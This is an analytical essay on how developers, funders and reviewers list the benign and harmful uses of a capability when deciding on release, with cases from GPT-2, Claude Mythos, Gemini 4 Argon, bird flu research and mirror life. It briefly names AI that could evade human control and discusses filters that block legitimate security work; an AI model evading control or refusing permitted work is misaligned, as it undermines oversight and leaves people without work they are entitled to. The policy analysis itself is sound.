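# How Imagined Uses of a Capability Shape Decisions to Release It

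## What a release decision is and how lists of uses enter it

A release decision is the choice to publish a new capability in full, in stages, to selected users only, or not at all. A capability is something that a model, a method or a scientific finding lets people do, such as clone a voice or find flaws in software. Whoever decides has to think about what other people would do with the capability. The use list is the set of good and bad uses they consider, whether written down or only discussed.

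OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) is a compact example. The AI company's post of 14 February introduced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 wrote a continuation, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI expected that people could use systems like it for writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation between languages and better speech recognition. It could also imagine four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

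OpenAI then withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It released a much smaller version of the model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. OpenAI said it did this because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

The two lists are the same length, but the benefits are products a company might build, while the harms are things a person might do to somebody. OpenAI also added a catch-all for uses nobody has named ("other applications we can't yet anticipate"), but only to the list of harms. Biased language is on neither list, though it was part of the reason for withholding. OpenAI published no estimate of how often people would do these things, or how much good or harm would follow, so readers can see little of how it weighed the benefits against the harms.

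OpenAI also considered more than the lists. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to argue about publication. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### The options

Withholding the large model while releasing a small one is one of many ways to combine withholding and release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed systems, whose existence may be secret; staged release; hosted access; access through a programming interface; downloadable models; and fully open systems, which include the data and code. More openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system but makes its risks harder to control. Four options are enough for thinking about lists of uses.

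A full release makes the capability available to anyone. For a model, this means publishing the weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The developer then has little chance of tracking how people use the model, and users can disable safety controls such as content filters.

Staged release means releasing weaker versions of a model first and watching how people use them before releasing stronger ones. When OpenAI adopted the method for GPT-2 in May 2019, it said the purpose was to allow time to assess the models, discuss what they mean for society, and evaluate the effects after each stage. A variant keeps the model the same and gives more people access at each stage. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of letting auditors and expert red-teamers, who probe a system for weaknesses, use a model before the public does. Leaks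 can cut a stage short: Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later.

Restricted access gives a capability only to chosen users or for chosen purposes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a large example. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance firms and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, instead of making it generally available. In June access expanded to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By October Anthropic was sorting applicants for its strongest cyber capabilities into three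 tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the factors Anthropic weighs: the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic can confirm the applicant's identity, the legal environment the applicant operates in, and who the work is ultimately for.

A developer can withhold a whole model or only part of a finding. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its safety standard. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish the methods used to find the weaknesses,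 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The release option a developer chooses determines who is allowed to use a capability, but permission alone doesn't make people able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, and breaks access down into resourcing, usability and utility. A downloadable model that needs expensive hardware may reach fewer people than a closed model with a chat window. In each of these cases, the developer decides about its own product, although the joint statement shows some government involvement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving regulators control of the tiers and sorting users by purpose.

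### The same act under either heading

A use is benign if the people deciding on release consider it legitimate and either beneficial or harmless. Misuse is use that is intended to harm or that breaks the developer's rules. A capability is dual use if it can be used in both ways. These definitions depend on the user's intention, the developer's rules, or the opinion of the people deciding, and don't describe the act itself.

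OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A program's maintainer could paste in the source code with this request, get a list of flaws, and fix them. An intruder could paste in the same code, call it "my code", get the same list, and use the worst flaw to write an attack. The two exchanges are identical through the model's reply, so the request doesn't show who is asking or what they will do with the list.

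A developer who blocks such requests blocks the maintainer too, and OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have long hindered good-faith work. It responded by checking the person, through a programme based on identity and trust. Anthropic says that anyone may use its generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that its filters may interrupt later work, such as confirming that an attack functions.

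"Finding software flaws" therefore belongs under both benefits and harms in a use list. An entry that names only the act, without the user and the purpose, is of very little help in deciding whether to release a capability.

### Four ways a use list can fail

It helps to write down what a list would have to contain if someone wanted to add it up. Let n be how often people put the capability to a given use, and v the good (positive) or harm (negative) done each time. The total is then

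n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

with one term for each use. Few deciders will have numbers good enough for this, but the sum keeps apart mistakes that are easy to run together.

If a use is missing from a list, its term counts as zero. Whether it is missing can depend on how broadly one reads the entries. In its GPT-2 post, OpenAI mentioned that it could tune the model on Amazon reviews and have it write new ones for a chosen star rating and product category. Neither list names fake product reviews, so they are an omission unless one counts them as faked content for social media. Completeness, the share of the uses that matter which a list contains, can be measured by number or by consequence. A list with nine of ten uses is 90% complete by number, but much less complete by consequence if the tenth use does most of the harm.

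People who list a use may still misjudge how often it will occur. OpenAI's worry was mainly about quantity, since spam and misleading news are much older than GPT-2, and two of the four malicious uses it listed begin with the word "automate". But without a rate, the entry "spam" could mean a trivial increase or a very large one.

Deciders can also foresee a use but misjudge its consequences. Doctors knew they were giving thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative, but they did not know that it caused severe malformations in the fetus. Two findings about cryptography suggest that a judgement of consequences can also settle a decision by itself. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES, and noted that neither affected any system in production.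 In December the company withheld its methods for the second finding. An attacker would use either finding to break cryptography, so the most likely reason the company treated them differently is how much each would break.

Finally, the list may name the right act but the wrong user. This error is awkward because it changes both n and v. A flaw-finding model has a very different effect when a criminal group uses it than when fifty maintainers do. Restricted access depends heavily on identifying users correctly, and Solaiman notes that people get around it by sharing a login or a screen, or by sending the weights to a colleague. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers because it thinks capabilities are more likely to spread from them to others.

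The four failures can overlap. For example, one could describe the thalidomide disaster as a case of misjudging the user, since the harm came from pregnant patients taking the drug.

### Why benefits and harms may fail differently

Thalidomide's harm came from a use that everyone knew about, but the original list of its uses also left out benefits. Doctors now prescribe it for leprosy, advanced multiple myeloma and certain complications of HIV infection, according to the US National Library of Medicine.

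One drug is not enough to establish a general pattern, but there are reasons to expect some asymmetry. People have long presumed benefits and demanded proof of harms. A United Nations University text describes an earlier legal and political climate in which society expected innovations to do far more good than damage overall. Innovators were not liable for unforeseen harm unless somebody could show gross negligence, and the injured had to prove both injury and fault. When people assume that innovations are beneficial overall, they have little reason to list the specific benefits.

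The vocabulary of assessment, by contrast, draws more attention to harms. Clarke (2025) uses one word for positive effects, "benefits", and three for negative ones: "impacts" if they are direct, "implications" if they are indirect, and "risks" if they depend on something else happening. An analyst who uses these terms as headings will look for indirect harms but has no similar prompt to look for indirect benefits.

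Solaiman argues that the risks of powerful systems are hard to list partly because malicious users and their incentives keep changing. Developers will probably learn more slowly about the benefits they overlook than about the harms. If they release a capability with an overlooked harm, some of the victims will complain, but people who would have gained from a withheld capability may never find out. This does not establish whether a typical list omits more harms or more benefits.

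### Technology assessment

Governments began to organise this sort of foresight well before AI companies needed it. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, done to inform decisions about it. *What is technology assessment?* (Banta, 2009) traces the term to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives under Emilio Daddario in the 1960s. Early topics included supersonic transport, pollution and genetic screening. Joe Coates's formal definition of 1976, reproduced in the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Technology Assessment*, stresses consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". He used television as an example, tracing its effects from emptier local clubs to isolated households, to couples who relied too heavily on each other, and finally to divorce.

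Nobody could promise to predict chains like that, but *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) set up an Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A list of uses has the same two columns, one for benefits and one for harms.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* traces an earlier argument over who should write such a list through the legislative hearings. The National Academy of Engineering wanted task forces of experts, while the National Academy of Sciences wanted people to represent interests too diffuse to represent themselves. The first bill, in 1967, proposed a governing board made up entirely of public members. The final act instead put public members on an advisory council, with no seats on the board.

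The office produced about 750 studies before Congress cut off its funding in 1995. By then, several European parliaments had begun to follow its example. The office could advise but could not stop anything. A developer making a release decision, by contrast, has full power over the product and a stake in the answer.

### From listing to correcting

A release decision, followed through to the end, has five steps. The first is listing the possible uses. The second is judging, even if only by feel, how often each use would occur, what its consequences would be and who would be likely to attempt it. The third is deciding which option to choose based on those judgements. The fourth is observing what people do with the capability once they have it, and the fifth is correcting the list, the judgements or the access in response. By 14 February 2019, OpenAI had listed, judged and decided, and it promised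 to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

How much a developer can correct a release decision later depends on the option it chose. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw the access it grants, but a developer that has published its weights can't take them back. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it has become difficult to control. Staged release tries to reveal some of the effects before the developer takes an irreversible step.

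## How AI developers list uses when they decide on a release

Developers rarely list everything they expect people to do with a model in one place. They name some uses in a launch post, others in a model card or usage policy, and the most dangerous ones in a safety framework.

Developers tend to list a model's benefits in the launch post, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. A model card is a short standard description published alongside the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format, including a section on intended use where the developer names the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope. Out-of-scope uses can include both misuse and harmless tasks the model does badly. A system card is longer, and large developers use it mainly to report tests of a model's abilities and safety. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A safety framework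 sets rules for which dangerous capabilities the developer itself must test for and what it must do if it finds one.

Usage policies and safety frameworks constrain what people do, and both mostly cover harms. If a developer leaves a misuse out of its framework, perhaps nobody will test for it, whereas leaving a benefit out of a launch post loses the developer a little publicity.

### Model cards in practice

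Many developers leave the cautionary parts of a model card blank. Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding these cards was moderately associated with more weekly downloads, which gives developers some practical reason to write them.

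Rao and colleagues, in *RiskRAG* (2025), drew on about 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% copied their text from a small set of other cards. That leaves about one card in 180 with original text about risks. Some of the copying is reasonable, because many models on the site are slightly altered versions of the same few models and share their weaknesses. But people often alter a model for a new use, and copied text won't cover the new use.

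Both studies describe a site where anyone can upload a model, so they provide little evidence about how a large company decides on a major release.

### Safety frameworks start from harms

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.4 took effect in July, as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The policy's introduction mentions benefits, such as faster scientific discovery and better health care and education, but only in general terms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also based their 2025 frameworks on harms. Each company identified a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and set levels at which it would add safeguards or hold a model back. None set a comparable level for benefits.

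Official guidance in the United States took the same approach. NIST, the country's standards agency, drafted voluntary guidelines in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They gave developers seven objectives, from identifying potential misuse to disclosing how they manage it, and all seven concern misuse or keeping unauthorised people away from the model. Even the definition of "dual-use", which comes from a 2023 executive order, gives three examples of what such a model might do that are all harmful: make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

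NIST concedes that developers will struggle to list the misuses of a general-purpose model, since people use it in fields the developer never considered. Listing its benefits must be hard for the same reason.

The draft also tells developers to count only marginal risk, meaning the misuse a model adds to what people could do already. For spam, the harm to enter is then roughly

(n with the model − n without it) × v

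if each message does the same harm either way. The model's contribution may be smaller than it looks, because a serious attack usually takes a chain of tasks and the model helps with only some of them. Benefits need the same subtraction. OpenAI didn't make it in 2019 when it listed translation among GPT-2's benefits, although people already had translation software.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, commented on an earlier version of the guidance. They wanted the demands on each developer to depend on the benefits and risks it produces and on its ability to bear the cost. Under this proposal, benefits would help determine how much paperwork a developer must do, rather than whether it should release a particular model.

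The same comments advise against deciding on deployment by comparing an estimated probability and severity of harm with a fixed limit. Schuett and colleagues would also allow limits on capabilities, which require a developer to have adequate safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. With these limits, somebody imagines the misuse while writing the framework, perhaps a year or more before the release, and staff then test for the ability. They don't have to guess how many people would use it, which is an advantage, but they won't test for a misuse that nobody imagined at the start.

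One can defend a framework that covers only harms on the grounds that a company selling a model already has every reason to consider the uses customers will pay for, but less commercial reason to consider harms. This defence is weaker for benefits that earn the company little, such as a clinic's better records or a hobbyist's project.

Anthropic records benefits of that kind after release, in a Public Benefit Report that it will publish annually. The 2026 report describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office produced an Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day, and how a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare's prose began reading *Hamlet* (Anthropic, 2026). A launch committee would be very unlikely to list the second use in advance.

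When senior staff do list benefits and misuses together, they describe the misuses more specifically. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) placed the benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life, and gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse. Staff can test before release whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is hard to know what test would show that it reduces poverty.

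### GPT-4o images: making room for uses nobody named

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT with GPT-4o. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025), by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explains that in setting the rules, the company moved away from refusing whole sensitive topics and tried to block only what would cause real-world harm.

Jang argues that staff overlook some uses and undervalue others. After each launch, Jang wrote, staff discover "use cases we never imagined", along with others that look obvious in hindsight. Staff would also catch themselves asking whether anyone really needs better memes when people could use them to hurt somebody. Jang thinks this question is unfair because it requires each small, everyday benefit to outweigh a hypothetical worst case. In the previous section's sum, a meme has a tiny v and an enormous n, and a person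 who compares one meme with one victim considers only v.

In 2019 OpenAI listed a catch-all entry only under harms, but Jang included one under benefits for the ideas and innovations that never appear because a company feared the worst. Including it probably helped make the policy more permissive, though how much weight such an entry should get is a separate question.

The launch rules went topic by topic:

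- For public figures, OpenAI declined to judge who was important enough to protect. It set up an opt-out list for anyone the model could depict.
- The model had previously refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian. OpenAI dropped such refusals because they implied that these features were offensive.
- Hate symbols could appear in educational or cultural settings, while staff worked on better ways to detect misuse.
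- For users under 18, the company chose tighter limits throughout.

The dropped refusals show how a list of harms can go wrong. Their designers were presumably thinking of mockery and overlooked users who wanted a picture that looked like them. The opt-out list, meanwhile, protects only people who know about it.

Jang's post is good evidence that OpenAI's staff miss benign uses, since the admission comes from someone who helped write the rules. But Jang gives no example of a use they missed and doesn't say how many there are. The same limited perspective would also cause them to miss harms, which Jang discusses much less.

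### Claude Mythos: naming the uses and choosing the users

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, naming the uses it expected and giving the model to organisations likely to pursue them. It expected these partners to concentrate on detecting vulnerabilities in their own systems, testing compiled programs without seeing the source code, securing devices such as laptops, and penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

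The company could also point to results, and few launch posts describe a benefit so precisely. The model had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Both flaws now have fixes.

Yet Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and the restriction applied to everything it could do. Anthropic said nothing about uses outside security except that such models would bring "myriad other benefits", and it published no estimate of what the public would lose by waiting.

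Anthropic next released the successor model, Mythos 5, to the public as Claude Fable 5, with dual-use security work blocked. This restored much of the benefit lost under the first restriction, but an Anthropic manager told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter would block some legitimate security work. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

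Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the US commerce secretary cleared Anthropic in late June to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while a government order continued to restrict Fable 5. Mythos 5, the less guarded version, therefore came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew who would use it.

In August, Anthropic found a way to offer one use of Claude Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. The customer submits code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer can't instruct the model to write an attack. Anthropic calls the risk "much lower" than with direct access, which seems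 right. Some risk remains because the tool is meant for code the customer owns, and an intruder who got somebody else's code past that condition would still learn its weak points.

This design suits a team that wants patches, but it is less useful to a penetration tester, who needs a working attack to show that a flaw matters. Penetration testers can apply for one of three tiers of direct access, which Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* calls Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers may apply for Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the public models block most security work for everyone else, and the company is still trying to make them block fewer harmless coding requests.

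Finding a software flaw helps users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company would steadily move its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them. The Public Benefit Report says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws before attackers could exploit them, but this figure doesn't show how many were repaired.

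### Gemini 4 Argon: results on one side, categories on the other

Google made a similar choice on 30 September 2026, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without the safeguards that limit security work. According to Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), paying software developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access next.

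Google described Argon's benefits mostly by listing what the model had already done. Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier models had missed it. Argon had also freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres and rewritten 32,000 lines of a video decoder in a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The new decoder ran 2.7 times faster than an earlier rewrite. Google chose which results to report, and Zorz notes that the company did not name the hospital software or say whether anyone had patched it.

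Google listed possible misuses by broad category: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It said that teams inside and outside the company had tested the safeguards by attacking them. Its benefits were concrete and its misuses vague, the reverse of Amodei's essay. A company can count its own successes before release, but it can't count misuses that haven't happened yet. Neither document describes benefits and misuses in comparable terms, so a reader can't calculate the net benefit.

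The planned order of access also reflects a judgement about users. Google could vet the defenders one by one. It is less clear why subscribers to the top plan would be safer than other members of the public, though there are fewer of them and each leaves a payment record. Google said it was adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers, so it may have limited access partly to learn from a smaller group first.

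### Saxe's case against restriction

In July, the security researcher Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions like these make everyone less safe. Saxe accepts that attackers can use the strongest models to find flaws and break into networks, but argues that defenders stand to gain more.

Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They control the software, so they can check it with AI before they ship it. They also have more room to improve. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they like by traditional means, according to Saxe, so a better tool adds little to what they can do. Restricting a model also doesn't deny attackers much. Models with downloadable weights are only a few months behind closed ones, and an attacker can strip out their safety training and tune them for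 attacks. Attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model because the company's staff would be watching.

Saxe concludes that developers should make these capabilities widely available in closed models, and detect and cut off abusers. This would still leave developers some control.

Anthropic made the case for restriction in an August post, though not in reply to Saxe. It said that releasing the model to selected defenders first gave them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Anthropic had itself predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread. It agrees with Saxe on that point but disagrees about the value of a delay.

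That depends largely on how fast people repair software. If Saxe is right about downloadable models, the delay lasts a few months. In that time the makers of a major browser can fix a great deal, while a hospital running old software may fix nothing. Saxe can also reply that more defenders would make more repairs in the same months, a strong point against a programme that began with about fifty organisations.

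Saxe's evidence that attackers gain little is weaker. Saxe notes that people have had AI capable of social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, for several years, and attackers have not transformed their operations. But tricking people was already easy, while finding an unknown flaw in a major operating system took rare expertise, so a model that supplies that expertise could change much more. Saxe also notes that the crisis restrictionists predicted had not arrived by July. That may be partly because Anthropic had been keeping its strongest model for finding flaws from the public since April, a policy Saxe opposes.

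When a developer blocks by default, its mistakes fall on legitimate users, who lose time or give up, whereas allowing by default and watching for abuse can let attackers get a working exploit before anyone closes the account. The speed of the monitoring matters a great deal, and neither side gives a figure for it.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger downloadable models, for a reason that most lists of uses leave out. If they don't, Saxe expects businesses to run Chinese models and let them execute commands on their servers. Saxe thinks this danger dramatically outweighs the help that open releases would give attackers, but offers no estimate of either. Still, people use something else when a developer withholds a model, so a release decision should take into account the consequences of the substitute.

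### Cryptography: withholding the method

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same issue with a finding, the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December 2026. They named the benign use, writing that they test what their models can do to cryptography before release partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. In this case, that means moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of schemes that rests on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

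For this use, withholding the method does defenders rather little harm, because a bank needs to know only that it should replace a scheme, not how to break it, which is what an attacker needs to know. Besides the methods, the companies withheld the exact dates of discovery and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published other AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum schemes. Goldwasser (2026) writes in the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that one of these results, an attack, would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. Goldwasser won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. The essay came out the day before the joint statement,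 which cites it approvingly.

Goldwasser argues that a finding that threatens systems in use should be disclosed with care, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she considers slowing research a mistake, since nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in more cryptography, as *Fortune* disclosed beside the essay.

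The companies agree with Goldwasser about research, but two points in the essay fit less well with what they did. The first is that trust in cryptography comes largely from open inquiry and independent review. Outsiders who can't see the method can't fully check the companies' assurance that the new standards are unaffected. The second is that AI can help design stronger schemes, a benign use the companies left out.

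That omission could matter because the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers check whether a scheme is secure by trying to break it, so these safeguards could also stop designers from testing new schemes.

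## How funders and reviewers ask for benefits and harms

AI companies largely decide for themselves how to write their use lists. Scientists who want a grant or a publication have to answer questions that someone else wrote, and the wording of those questions affects which uses they list.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in the United States, asks applicants for a Broader Impacts statement about how their work could benefit society. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) proposed in a letter to the NSF that it also ask about harm. The NSF's instructions already give examples of benefits, and the institute suggested adding their opposites, such as lowering people's trust in science.

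Applicants describe the benefits and harms of their own proposals while competing for limited money. A plausible benefit helps a proposal, and the applicant loses nothing if it never comes about, while a serious harm gives reviewers a reason to fund someone else. Asking about harms doesn't remove this incentive, because applicants can name a mild harm or call a serious one unlikely. The question's effect then depends largely on who checks the answer, how early they see it, and what they can do about it.

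### The bird flu papers

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects. The government had no general policy for reviewing such work before funding it, so the main review of benefits and harms began when the papers were almost ready to print.

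The researchers argued that health officials could look for the same changes in wild viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. Laboratories could also check whether existing vaccines and drugs would work, and governments that doubted H5N1 could spread among mammals would have a reason to prepare. Critics feared that somebody would copy the work to make a weapon, or that the virus would escape from a laboratory.

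In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason would get those details separately. Nobody found a way to run this form of restricted access. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because there was no practical way to decide who should get the details and to stop them spreading.

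In late March the board looked at revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier's revision also made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

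The list of uses hardly changed between December and March, but the board revised its estimates of how much harm and good would follow, and it lost the option it had preferred. The quality of the evidence behind the new estimates is disputed. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the speakers at the March meeting had been one-sided. Many of the people best able to explain the benefits were flu researchers, who had an interest in seeing such work published.

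### Testing a benefit against its alternatives

The board also had little time to examine whether health officials could get the same early warning another way. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments that could make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It then commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) is about a thousand pages long.

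Gryphon's analysts checked researchers' claims about the benefits of each kind of experiment. They identified a gap in scientific knowledge or public health that the work might help to fill, then looked for other ways to fill it, such as studying viruses collected from nature or improving a different technology. They also considered what else would have to happen before anybody benefited. In effect, they were looking for the marginal benefit, the counterpart of the marginal risk in NIST's draft guidelines.

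Vaccine makers need flu viruses that grow well in production, and Gryphon found few near-term substitutes for the research that supplies them. The case that research benefits surveillance was weaker. Officials used findings about particular mutations when judging how threatening an animal virus was, but the same mutation can act differently in another strain, and surveillance in many places was too sparse to give much warning.

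Gryphon estimated many of the risks in numbers, relative to research on unmodified viruses, but described the benefits in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. It left the government to weigh them. Gryphon also compared the research with alternatives, and that kind of comparison became part of policy. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, the new review framework required that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question.

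### US policy since 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy on federally funded research, to take effect a year later. It covers work on certain pathogens and toxins that others could readily misuse, and work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The researcher first decides whether a project falls under the policy. A committee at the researcher's institution then checks that judgement, assesses the risks and benefits, and drafts a plan for reducing the risks. The funding agency decides whether the plan is good enough. Projects that could create a pandemic pathogen also go through a department-level review.

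The researcher knows the project best, but also has the most to lose from starting a review. An executive order of 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, called for stronger independent oversight and for penalties of up to five years without federal research grants. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Until one takes effect, researchers must follow both the 2024 procedure and the suspension, which covers the whole category of research regardless of a project's expected benefits.

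### Mirror life

Funders seldom hear the case against a project from the people best placed to carry it out, but mirror life is an exception. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had been working towards making one, thought it would take at least a decade.

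They acknowledged that mirror-image drugs could last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down, and that mirror bacteria might produce such molecules cheaply. But they argued that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that it might have few natural predators, so an escape could do catastrophic and irreversible harm.

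They advised that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They did not oppose research on mirror-image drugs, since chemists can make the molecules without a living mirror cell. Most of the benefit is therefore available without creating the organism that could cause the worst harm. The advice was also easier to follow than in 2011 because it came before anyone had a finished result to give up.

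### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Machine learning conferences have mostly asked about harms at the end of a project. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, required a broader impact statement in every paper and told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

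That was 13 papers out of more than 9,000 submissions, so a frank statement was unlikely to either hurt a paper's chances or help them. The rules were also unclear. The conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but it said in the call for papers that it might reject one on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that a short, mild statement was safest.

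Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Authors effectively opted out for about 10% of papers (25% of theory papers and 2% of applied ones), as the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The longest statement, at more than 4,300 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions. In an earlier survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

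To compare benefits with harms, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They admit this measure is crude. An author who writes that a method could be used in hospitals has named a benefit without using any such word, so the true imbalance may be larger. They suggest that researchers have an incentive to discuss minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their own interests. Some authors may also have confused the requirement with funders' impact statements, which often stress benefits.

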